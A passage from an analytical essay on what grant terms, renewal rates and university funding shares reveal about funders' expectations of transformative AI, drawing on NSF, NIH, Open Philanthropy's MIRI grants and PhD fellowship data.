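Each researcher still receives $1 million a year for three years. But anyone who divides the amount committed so far by the three-year term will think the annualised grant size has tripled, from $333,000 to $1 million. The temporary fall in new grants might also look like a decision to back fewer, larger projects.

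Something similar happened with NSF's graduate fellowships, which provide three years of support. According to Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks changes in US research funding, the amount committed for each new fellowship rose from about $112,000 in 2024 to $258,000 in 2025, as NSF began committing all three years at once. Total payments to universities grew by only 6%, while the number of new fellowships fell from 2,036 to 1,500. Dividing the 2024 and 2025 commitments by three would wrongly suggest that yearly support had grown from $37,000 to $86,000.

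The number of fellowships then rose again. Grant Witness expected only about 1,100 in 2026 if forward funding continued, but NSF awarded a record 2,599 (Agarwal 2026, *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*). NSF may have gone back to yearly payments or found more money for the programme. Either way, we can't compare counts and amounts from these three years without knowing how NSF paid.

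NIH normally records each year of funding separately, so the change can affect estimates of a grant's term as well as its size. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) counts an award as forward-funded if its budget period is longer than a year and exactly matches the whole project period. Among new and competing research project grants, NIH made 1,067 such awards in fiscal year 2024 and more than 2,000 in 2025. A researcher who used the budget period as the grant term would conclude that many NIH grants had suddenly become several times longer.

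NSF has since gone further, and staff say they can no longer make most awards in yearly instalments, according to 文 (2026), *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of a *Nature* report. An NSF spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on longer and larger awards. NSF was on course to make about 6,100 new awards in fiscal year 2026, about 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024. The decline was due partly to forward funding and partly to about $1 billion of the agency's $8.8 billion budget being unavailable to its core programmes.

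#### Cancelled grants

Public agencies can also end a grant early. By 21 May 2025 NSF had cancelled 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025), a notice from COSSA, an association of social science organisations. AIP reports that dozens were among NSF's most prestigious awards for early-career faculty. The cancellations took effect immediately, under a clause in NSF's general conditions (University of Minnesota, *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities*, 2025).

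NSF said in *Updates on Priorities* (2025) that the cancelled awards no longer matched its priorities. It gave diversity, environmental justice and misinformation as examples of the awards' subjects, and listed AI among the administration's priorities. Researchers could not appeal to NSF, although a court order in June 2025 restored some grants. The cancellations are evidence of a change in political priorities and don't show when anyone at NSF expected transformative AI.

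Cancellations can still make NSF's horizon look shorter in the data. When NSF cancels an award, it changes the end date to the cancellation date. A three-year grant that began in September 2023 and was cancelled in April 2025 would then have a recorded term of 20 months.

### Which causes look like a short timeline?

Staging and a shortage of cash are the easiest causes to mistake for a short timeline, because they shorten the term the funder promises. Yearly instalments and cancellations mislead only if the observer uses the wrong date. To tell the causes apart, an observer would need to see how the funder behaves when something other than its timeline changes.

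| Cause | Effect on the grant term | Evidence that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Shorter, mainly for new grantees | The same grantee gets a longer term once it has a good record |
| Shortage of cash | Shorter | Terms lengthen after the funder secures a large, steady donor |
| Applicants' requests | Often shorter | The funder approves longer terms when applicants ask for them |
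| Yearly instalments | Shorter if the observer counts only the first payment | The award notice covers later years |
| Cancellation | Shorter in the updated record | An older copy of the record has a later end date |
| Too few grantmakers | Longer | Terms shorten after the funder hires more staff |
| Forward funding | None, but NIH terms can look longer | Total payments stay level while new commitments jump |

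These tests are harder to apply when a funder's timeline causes one of the other conditions. A funder that expects transformative AI soon may spend its reserves quickly and then be unable to promise more than six months of funding. Its grants would be short because its reserves were low, but the reserves would be low because of its timeline. A comparison limited to funders with equally low reserves would miss this part of the timeline's effect.

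## Do renewals show a longer horizon than the grant term does?

Judged by grant terms alone, a funder that makes three-year grants looks more patient than one that makes one-year grants. Renewals can reverse that order. Suppose a funder makes grants of T years and renews a constant share r of those that end. Every grantee gets a first grant, a share r gets a second, r² gets a third, and so on. The average number of grants is 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), so the expected total support is

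T / (1 − r)

A funder that makes one-year grants and renews 80% of them supports its average grantee for 1 / 0.2 = 5 years, compared with 3 / 0.7 ≈ 4.3 years for a funder that makes three-year grants and renews 30% of them.

Only 64% of grantees on one-year grants still have funding at the end of the third year, compared with all of those on three-year grants. After that, the one-year funder retains more of its grantees, with 51% going on to a fourth year compared with 30% for the three-year funder.

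Expected support also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how a database divides the money. The US health research agency NIH, for example, records each year of funding separately. Take a five-year grant with a 45% chance of renewal at the end. If a researcher mistakes it for five one-year grants, four of the five year-ends lead to more money automatically and the last one does so 45% of the time, which makes an apparent renewal rate of 4.45 / 5 = 89%. The term is now five times too short and the renewal rate almost twice too high, but the errors cancel:

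1 ÷ (1 − 0.89) ≈ 9.1 years

5 ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 9.1 years

Total support does not measure a funder's time horizon. In the simple model, transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, so a funder with a three-year median in 2020 still has a three-year median in 2023 if it hasn't arrived. The funder could renew the same one-year grant ten times and expect transformative AI soon each time. Epoch AI's 2026 renewal shows that Coefficient Giving thought three more years were worth funding, but it doesn't show what Coefficient Giving expected when it first funded the group.

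Past renewal rates are also biased, because every renewal so far took place in a world without transformative AI. Suppose three funders have each renewed 80% of their one-year grants, and each would stop if transformative AI arrived. To estimate its future renewal rate, each should multiply 80% by the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive that year. Despite their identical records, the funder with a median forecast of 30 years until transformative AI would then expect to support a new grantee for 4.6 years, compared with 3.9 years for the funder with a 10-year median and 2.7 years for the one with a three-year median.

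### How to count renewals

Computing a renewal rate requires grant end dates, which many AI safety funders don't publish, and a rule for how close together two grants must be for the second to count as a renewal.

The rule for when to look for a renewal affects how many a researcher finds. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examined R01 grants, NIH's main grant for independent laboratories, which usually last four or five years. Among those that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018, more than 20% had a gap of over 30 days before the new money began, and half of these gaps were longer than 88 days. A researcher who stopped looking 90 days after the end date would miss roughly one renewal in ten. Other renewals arrive long before the old grant ends, so the search has to start early as well.

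The most common mistake in calculating a renewal rate is to include grants that have not yet ended. If a funder makes 20 two-year grants every January from 2021 to 2026 and renews half of those that end, its list will contain 120 grants by December 2026, of which 80 have ended and 40 have led to a renewal. Dividing the 40 renewals by all 120 grants gives a rate of 33%, while dividing by the 80 that have ended gives the correct rate of 50%. The error is largest for fast-growing funders, because most of their grants are new.

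As with Apollo Research, someone who matched grants by receiving charity could miss the link between two grants to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy once renewed its support for the group with $100,000 over two years, paid "via" the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a separate nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* lists a later grant, from June 2022, under the group's own name.

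A grant may also go unrenewed because the grantee finished the project, took a job or found another funder, rather than because the funder refused. Only the applications would show which of these happened.

Exit grants, which end a funder's support, produce the opposite error. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* records $1,866,559 for a research and advocacy group, meant to cover about a year. The grant came six months after the previous one, so in a spreadsheet it looks like an early renewal from an enthusiastic funder. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* records $423,500 for a policy group in July 2024, and Open Philanthropy gave $582,000 to FABRIC on similar terms.

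A few exit grants change the result a lot. If 20 grants end and the funder follows 12 of them with more money, the renewal rate is 60%. If three of those 12 are exit grants, only 45% led to a continuing relationship, and the expected number of grants falls from 2.5 to 1.8. Exit grants belong in a total of the support grantees received, but not in an estimate of how long the funder wants to keep funding them.

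### Borrowing a method from medicine

Unfinished grants pose the same problem that medical researchers face when they study how long patients live after a treatment. Some patients are still alive when the study ends. Leaving them out or counting them as dead would make the treatment look worse than it is. Survival analysis instead uses the data on each patient for as long as the researchers could observe them.

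Applied to grants, the method works in steps. Suppose a funder gave two-year grants to 20 groups at the start of 2022 and to 20 more at the start of 2024, and someone looks at the record at the end of 2026. The outcome of the first grant is known for all 40 groups, and the funder renewed 24 of them, 12 from each year. The outcome of the second grant is known only for the 12 that began in 2022, and the funder renewed nine. The estimated chance that a group gets more than four years of support is

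(24 ÷ 40) × (9 ÷ 12) = 45%

In a simple count, nine of 40 groups, or 22.5%, would have passed four years, because the groups from 2024 would be counted as failures even though they could not yet have reached four years.

The method has two weaknesses here. It assumes that the groups from 2024 will fare like those from 2022, which is doubtful if the funder's timeline has changed in between. An observer might hope to detect that very change. The numbers are also small. Nine renewals out of 12 are compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 90%.

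### One grantee's record

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on the technical problem of building AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for years and explained its reasons in unusual detail, so these grants are a good test of what renewals show about a funder's time horizon.

| Award | Amount | Term | Annualised size | Time left on earlier grants |
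|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50m | None |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25m | Little or none |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33m | 20 months |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85m | 8 and 12 months |

The last column assumes that each grant began in the month of its award.

Between 2016 and 2017 the term tripled. With *a* at 1.5, the simple model would take this to mean that the median timeline grew from 1.4 years to 4.2. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* shows that the longer term followed instead from a better opinion of MIRI. A machine-learning researcher whom the funder trusted had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research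 overall, but now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, the 2019 grant supplemented the 2017 grant, which still had 20 months to run. It extended MIRI's funding by only four months, from October 2020 to February 2021, and mainly raised the yearly budget, so its shorter term doesn't show that the funder had grown more pressed for time. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and the funder saw the pros and cons much as before.

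Open Philanthropy added to the 2019 grant in November 2019 without creating a new record, so a count of renewals would miss the addition. MIRI later described about $1.06 million as the second half of the grant. If that was half of the original amount, the grant was originally about $2.1 million and the addition was roughly $0.5 million.

The funder's description of the 2020 grant gives no term. The two-year term comes from the grantee's announcement, MIRI (2020), which adds that the new money and the rest of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year. That was about 60% of the expected budget, compared with the roughly half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017. The amount of the 2020 grant also depends on the source. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, which excludes $1.46 million that was to come from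 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. That partnership fell through, and other funders paid instead.

This step is only weak evidence about timelines. A funder nearly certain that transformative AI would arrive before 2022 would have had little reason to put $4.38 million a year into a research programme it still had doubts about. But a funder with a median estimate of 10 years could have made the grant as easily as one with a median of 30.

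The formula T / (1 − r) assumes that each grant starts when the last one ends, so it overstates the time covered when grants overlap. Here the average term is two years and three of the four grants led to another, so the formula gives 2 / 0.25 = 8 years, which is also the sum of the four terms. Because of the overlaps, the grants covered only about five and a half years, from 2016 to early 2022.

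#### Why did the grants stop?

No large grant seems to have followed. In October 2025 MIRI's *Top Contributors* put Open Philanthropy's lifetime support at $14,758,050. The four grants above, plus one of $150,000 for a retraining programme, total within $2,000 of that. A survival analysis would record support as ending in early 2022, and a reader might suppose that the funder lost patience with slow research as its timeline shortened.

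MIRI's circumstances make this hard to establish. In May 2021, while the 2020 grant was still running, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI $15.6 million and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it $4.4 million (MIRI, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). Around the same time, MIRI began scaling back its alignment research. MIRI (2024) says it had come to think this research was moving far too slowly to prevent disaster, and had turned to informing policymakers and the public. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, and had not needed to raise money for some time. It didn't know whether its earlier funders would support the new work.

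The grants may have ended because MIRI didn't ask for a renewal, because Open Philanthropy would have refused one, or because the research they funded was winding down. If the research ended because of a belief about AI, the documented belief is MIRI's.

The anonymous gift is more informative about a donor's horizon than any of the renewals. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and held back the remaining $5.6 million until 2025. A donor whose median estimate for transformative AI was three years away would have seen about a 43% chance that the last part would become available before it arrived. The restriction is therefore weak evidence that the donor expected a longer timeline, although the donor may have only wanted to stop MIRI from growing too fast. A renewal rate would not reflect this restriction, because the money came as a single gift.

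In early 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $10 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) also reports $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The announcement names Moskovitz, not Coefficient, as the donor, so a study that groups grants by grantmaker would count no renewal. Grouping them by the source of the money would show that support resumed after about four years, for largely different work.

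Donor totals can't show whether a funder has made a new grant. By the end of April 2026, MIRI listed $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, about $1.2 million more than in October. The increase could be a new grant or older money for AI Impacts that MIRI had handled and only later added to the list.

### Which grants does NIH renew?

AI safety grants are too few to show what renewal generally depends on. NIH has far more data, and its renewals between 1980 and 2015 surely did not depend on forecasts of transformative AI. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, followed 103,164 funding cycles (the periods between competitive reviews) of R01 grants held by 37,222 investigators. NIH renewed grants after 45.2% of cycles overall, 40.4% of first cycles and 51.5% of later ones. The renewal rate is therefore higher for projects that have already been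 renewed, whereas the formula assumes it is constant.

The study tested whether investigators who took more risks were less likely to win a renewal. It measured risk in four ways, using the papers from each cycle, and compared renewal rates at the low and high ends of each scale. The comparisons controlled for the investigator's age, degree, gender, citations and earlier NIH funding, as well as the institution, year, cycle length and review panel.

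| Measure of risk | How the study calculated it | Drop in renewal rate, lowest to highest tenth | Same, allowing for the cycle's publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Distance between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | Share of topic pairs new to the investigator in the past five years | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
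| Standing out | Share of topic pairs that no other grantee in the same field was studying | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

Riskier work was renewed less often on all four measures. The last column adjusts for how many papers the investigator published and in which journals, which shrinks three of the gaps but widens the one for pivoting. It is unclear whether this adjustment is appropriate, because a risky project may lose its renewal by producing fewer good papers. Investigators who had proposed a change of direction and received NIH funding for it fared no better than those who changed direction without proposing it.

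Projects that combined topics new to the whole literature had higher renewal rates, so reviewers did not dislike new ideas as such. The penalty for risk tended to be larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, whose long records reviewers could judge.

These are correlations, and the study included only funded grants, so a missing renewal could mean that the investigator never applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt think this was uncommon. In 2015 NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications and renewed 35.9% of the grants in their sample. The two rates should be close if most investigators applied. A bigger uncertainty is that Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred the risk of a renewal proposal from the papers that came before it.

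If AI safety funders judge results in a similar way, a funder that moves into riskier research will renew fewer grants even if its timeline stays the same. Its expected support per grantee will fall, and an observer may mistake the greater risk-taking for a shorter timeline.

Budgets also affect renewals. NIGMS (2015), the NIH institute for general medical sciences, found that the share of new investigators who won a first renewal had fallen over ten years, much as success rates had for all its R01 applications. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) reported that NIH awarded 24% fewer R01s in 2025 than expected.

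A change in budget can strongly affect a funder's renewal rate. For example, a funder might have 50 two-year grants ending each year, renew 35 of them and start 15 new ones. Its renewal rate is 70%, and its expected support is 2 / 0.3 ≈ 6.7 years. Its budget then falls by a fifth, which leaves room for 40 awards. If it still wants to start 15 new grants, it can renew only 25, or 50%, and expected support drops to four years. The funder's horizon seems to have shrunk by 40%, although its views about AI and the grantees haven't changed. A growing budget would lengthen the apparent horizon in the same way.

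### What a late renewal costs

Two funders with the same expected support may still differ in how well their money works, because each renewal can go wrong. Tham and colleagues studied laboratories whose R01 grants NIH renewed late. They linked university payroll data to US tax records to compare staff in these laboratories with staff in similar ones whose money arrived on time. The causes of delay included late federal budgets and proposals that had to be reviewed again.

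In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member had no US job by three percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of these people appear to have left the country, and most published less or stopped publishing. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their counterparts. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were hit hardest, while professors kept their jobs. Gaps of more than 90 days were no more harmful than shorter ones, perhaps because people start looking for work before anyone knows how long the gap will be.

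An earlier paper by Tham, summarised in IRIS's *Science, interrupted* (2023), found that laboratories with a funding gap cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the gap to a year after it. In the worst month, they cut spending by over 90%.

Delays can also grow for reasons unrelated to the work. NIH continues about 50,000 existing grants each year, and before 2025 fewer than 1,000 continuations a year came more than 60 days late. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 3,672 projects had gaps at least that long, according to Grant Witness' *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (2026).

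Someone who lives on one-year grants for five years needs four renewals. If each renewal has a 20% chance of arriving late, they have a 59% chance of at least one gap (1 − 0.8⁴), a risk they would avoid with a single five-year grant. The 20% is illustrative, because AI safety funders don't publish how often their renewals are late.

A second source of money seems to remove most of the danger of a gap between grants. Tham and colleagues found no effect of a gap on jobs or pay in laboratories with several R01s. MIRI had a different protection, since it tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve. An independent researcher on a six-month stipend usually has no second source of money and no such reserve.

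## Does a larger share of multi-year university awards mean a longer horizon?

Universities protect many researchers from gaps in funding. A professor usually keeps a salary between grants, and a PhD student has a place on a programme that lasts several years. A funder that wanted slow research might therefore favour universities, so the share of its money that goes to multi-year university awards might show how far ahead it plans.

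This share is a funder's multi-year awards to universities in some period divided by all its AI safety awards in the same period. It can be measured in dollars or number of awards, and multi-year can mean at least two years or at least three. Four Open Philanthropy awards show how much the share depends on these choices. Two of them, the Oxford and FAR.AI grants, appeared earlier. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* reproduce the funder's descriptions of the other two.

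| Recipient | Type | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, AI governance programme | University | $5.4m | 4 years |
| University of Texas at Austin | University | $0.9m | 2 years |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | $28.7m | 3 years |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Think tank | $11.5m | 2 years |

With a two-year threshold, multi-year university awards make up 50% of the four awards but only 14% of the money. With a three-year threshold, the Texas award no longer counts, and the figures fall to 25% and 12%. New York University's $2.1 million benchmark project is not among the four and has no stated term. Including it would make the dollar share at the two-year threshold 13% if the project lasted less than two years, or 17% if it lasted longer.

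The dollar share is the product of two other shares:

S = u × m

Here u is the universities' share of all the money, and m is the share of the universities' money that comes in multi-year awards. All four awards last at least two years, so m is 100% at the lower threshold and S equals u. Most of Open Philanthropy's stated terms are two years or more, so for this funder a change in S would mostly reflect a change in which kinds of organisation got the money, rather than longer awards.

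### Why university money might be a sign of patience

Part of what a funder buys from a university is training. Suppose a student spends five years on a PhD and then 30 years working on AI safety. With the constant yearly rate h from the simple model, the expected number of years before transformative AI arrives is

during the PhD: (1 − e^(-5h)) / h

after the PhD: e^(-5h) × (1 − e^(-30h)) / h

| Funder's median | Expected years during the PhD | Expected years after it |
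|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 4.7 | 19.3 |
| 10 years | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 3 years | 3.0 | 1.4 |

A funder with a 30-year median expects about 14 times as much work from the trained researcher as a funder with a three-year median does. If both care mainly about the researcher's later career, they should disagree strongly about paying for PhDs.

But students also do research during the degree, and the two funders' expectations for that research differ by a factor of only 1.6. Stephen Casper of MIT, for example, joined the 2022 class of a PhD fellowship in AI safety. The fellowship's page lists three papers from 2023 that Casper co-authored, on subjects such as getting language models to reveal their harmful behaviour and the limits of training them with human feedback. A funder with a short time horizon could support a student for work like that alone, without counting on anything the student does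 after the degree.

The type of institution is also a poor guide to how long research takes to produce useful results, which is the delay a short timeline should make a funder avoid. Some universities do the slow, theoretical work that the argument attributes to them, but several of Open Philanthropy's university grants pay for benchmarks of current AI agents, which are useful almost at once. Some of the slowest theory in the field has come from outside universities, for example from MIRI and from Vanessa Kosoy's work for the Long-Term Future Fund.

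### Who decides that a fellowship lasts five years?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, runs the fellowship that Casper held. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. Students in the US, UK and Canada also receive $40,000 a year to live on. The fellowship also includes $10,000 for research expenses.

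Open Philanthropy ran a similar scheme, the Open Phil AI Fellowship. According to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, it supported students through the fifth year of their PhD, also with a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 in research support each year. Both funders most likely settled on five years because American PhDs take about that long. A funder that supports a PhD student has to plan for the whole degree or trust that someone else will pay for the rest.

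The Long-Term Future Fund made the same allowance for Richard Ngo's PhD. Open Philanthropy also varied the term with the student. In 2018, the year of its first five-year fellowships, it gave two other AI researchers about $159,000 over two years for their degrees, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*. Since it made both kinds of award in the same year, the difference in length is very unlikely to reflect a change in its timeline.

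Even the five years may overstate how long most students received support. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* describes $1,135,000 over five years for seven students, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* describes $1,840,000 over five years for eleven. The figures for the classes in between come from Open Philanthropy sources, including *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*. Most are estimates, because future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain.

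| Class | Students | Total | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,135,000 | $162,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

$167,000 covers 3.3 years of the stipend and research support at $50,000 a year, not counting any tuition. Unless the 2022 students received less than the advertised amounts, many of them must have been partway through their degrees. Five years was probably the longest term in the class rather than the usual one.

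The fellowship is also hard to count because Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists each class as a single grant, so 40 students appear as five awards. Suppose another funder made 20 grants in a year, four of them multi-year awards to universities, and also supported a class of 11 PhD students. Multi-year university awards would make up 24% of its grants (5 of 21) if the class counted as one award, and 48% (15 of 31) if each student counted separately. Open Philanthropy's list also names the recipient as "Open Phil AI Fellowship", so a search for universities among the recipients would miss all $8.6 million.

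The number of students fell from ten in 2020 to four in 2021, although applications rose slightly, from more than 380 to 397. The number of students then rose to eleven. Open Philanthropy chose students for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in AI's long-term effects, so the dip may reflect who applied. Someone with data from only the first four years might have mistaken the dip for a shortening timeline.

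The 2022 class is the last on the list, but Open Philanthropy also funds graduate study through a broader programme, described in *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition*. A count of fellowships might miss a student who moved to that programme, even though Open Philanthropy would still be paying for the PhD.

#### A fellowship on pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) will not accept applications for any of its fellowships in autumn 2026, including its postdoctoral fellowships and its PhD fellowships in US–China AI governance. In *Fellowships*, FLI explains that it wants to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction". It has no date for reopening and does not mention when it expects transformative AI.

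A shorter timeline may explain the pause, but the announcement gives no reason to prefer that explanation over others. The same page still includes the argument that it is prudent to start AI safety research now because it may take decades. That passage is a general introduction to FLI's research community and may be much older than the pause, so it is not good evidence of a long timeline either.

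FLI has also explained its funding of academics by saying it wants AI safety researchers to be free from financial conflicts of interest. New fellows must agree to donate half their pay if, within two years of finishing the fellowship, they join a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A funder that values independence from these companies has a reason to prefer universities whether transformative AI is three years away or 30.

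A list of new awards would show the pause at once, but a list of active awards would show FLI supporting students for years ahead even if it never reopened the programme. FLI lists 15 technical PhD fellows: eight from the class of 2022, three from 2023 and two each from 2024 and 2025. A student who started in 2025 could have funding until 2030.

#### Starting a laboratory

Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call also offered start-up money for new university labs. New professors and people still looking for a faculty job could apply. Someone who found a job that autumn might recruit a first PhD student in 2026, and that student would graduate in about 2031.

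In the same call, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was prudent to prepare for AI automating most of today's knowledge work "in just a few years". A funder sure of this would get little from a laboratory's first graduates, but one that only thought it was possible could sensibly fund the laboratory in case progress was slower. New professors can also begin experiments on existing models before they have students.

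Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund new laboratories is better evidence of its time horizon than the length of the grants, as with its decision to join NSF's programme. It could have put all the money into six-month projects, so the offer is some evidence that it did not consider transformative AI almost certain to arrive within two or three years.

### A share of what?

A funder can also lower its university share without giving universities any less. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Suppose it gave universities $40 million in multi-year awards each year. That figure is invented, but the totals are real:

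2024: $40m ÷ $168m = 24%

2025: $40m ÷ $351m = 11%

2026: $40m ÷ $1,000m = 4%

The share falls by five sixths even though nothing changes for the universities. The 2026 figure would also depend heavily on one month, because Coefficient committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

To keep the share at 24% in 2026, Coefficient would have had to raise its university awards from $40 million to about $238 million. At the AI Fellowship's average of $215,000 per student, that would pay for around 1,100 PhD students. The fellowship never took more than 11 in a year, and its 2021 round had 397 applicants. Laboratories could use some of the money, but a professor can supervise only so many students, and universities appoint new professors slowly. An existing nonprofit can grow faster. When a funder's budget rises sixfold in two years, its university share may fall just because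 universities can't expand that fast.

Counting awards instead of dollars doesn't solve the problem. Manifund estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety through 226 grants in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient's own total. If the hypothetical $40 million for universities had been split into 60 awards, universities would have received 27% of the grants and 10% of the money. If Coefficient later gave nonprofits the same total in fewer, larger grants, universities' share of the grants would rise, but their share of the money wouldn't change.

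A single grant can distort this measure for a small fund. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $1.2 million in 2025, so one PhD grant like Ngo's, worth up to $150,000 over three years, could be over 12% of its giving. That would make its horizon look longer than that of a funder that gave universities $40 million out of $351 million, or about 11%.

The university total in dollars is therefore worth reporting next to the share. If the total also fell, the funder would have cut university funding, which would be better evidence of a change in priorities than a lower share alone. The cut would still not show whether the change came from a new timeline.

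### Do longer grants make academic research longer-term?

The argument so far depends on long university grants leading to long-term research. When presenting their survey, Myers and Tham noted that HHMI, the Wellcome Trust and NIH have all justified longer grants for roughly this reason. HHMI hoped for more risk-taking, Wellcome for bold projects and NIH for new lines of inquiry. If professors would do much the same work with a shorter grant, a funder's choice of a long one is weaker evidence of the research it wanted.

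Myers and Tham collected the email addresses of 264,036 professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities and wrote to a random half of them between October 2022 and March 2023. Only 3.3% completed the survey, which left 4,175 professors who did research. Respondents might differ from non-respondents, so Myers and Tham randomly varied the reminders and rewards they offered and used the resulting differences in completion to correct for this. Completion ranged from 1.9% with no reminders or rewards to 4.5% with the most of both. The correction made little difference to their estimates of how professors value money and time.

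The hypothetical grants could pay for any research and ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and from two to ten years. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list of five. The effect of a new term on the chance of picking a change is approximately

β × ln(new term ÷ old term)

where β is the estimate for that change. Doubling the term multiplies β by 0.69, which gives the third column below. The fourth column does the same for the amount.

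| Change | Professors who picked it | Effect of doubling the term | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 points | −1.7 points |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +0.6 points | −1.1 points |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 points | −0.2 points |

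After allowing for the number of effects they tested, Myers and Tham found clear evidence only for the two effects on speed and for the effect of larger grants on expanding existing projects.

Tenured professors, whose jobs are secure, responded more strongly than the average suggests. Doubling the grant's term raised their interest in riskier projects by about seven points more than it did for professors without tenure. Someone who faces a decision on their job in two years may gain little freedom from a ten-year grant.

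These results give an AI safety funder that wants research done quickly little reason to insist on short university grants. Cutting a grant from four years to two would make a professor only about four percentage points more likely to prioritize speed. But the professors had not competed for the grant and had to pick exactly two changes, so the results show only how their priorities shifted.

#### What professors would pay for time

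In a second exercise, Myers and Tham offered each professor a shorter grant, averaging 3.5 years and $782,000, and asked how much money would make a longer one equally attractive. The longer grants averaged eight years and the professors' answers averaged $607,000, so on average they would give up slightly less than a quarter of the money for a grant more than twice as long.

Myers and Tham summarised such answers with the formula

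v = A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where v is the value of the grant to the professor, A is its amount and D its duration. Their estimate of γ is about 0.77. In 2015 NIH introduced a scheme that made a similar trade for real, with longer and more flexible support for less money. AAMC's *NIH funds more long-term grants* reports an average cut of about 12% for researchers funded by the general medical sciences institute. If the cut applied to the whole grant, the formula implies that the average professor would accept it in return for a term about 50% longer, leaving aside the scheme's other attractions. One participant valued being able to promise new postdocs a job even near the end of a grant.

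Professors can care less about how long a grant lasts because little of their income depends on grants. Those in the survey earned about $157,000 on average, of which about $25,000 depended on outside funding. An independent researcher whose whole income is a six-month stipend would probably give up much more money for another year of funding, so the result doesn't apply to most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees.

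The second exercise also suggests that longer grants change who applies. Professors who were more comfortable with risk cared more about a grant's size relative to its length. A funder that offered longer but smaller grants to encourage bold research might therefore attract researchers who are less comfortable with risk.

#### Evidence from real grants

HHMI's appointments seem to have had larger effects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH funding. It dropped scientists with no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices in field, earlier successes and other respects.

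In the preferred estimates, HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers among the top 1% most cited by 97%. HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They used newer scientific keywords and moved further from their earlier subjects, which suggests they were exploring and not just doing more of the same.

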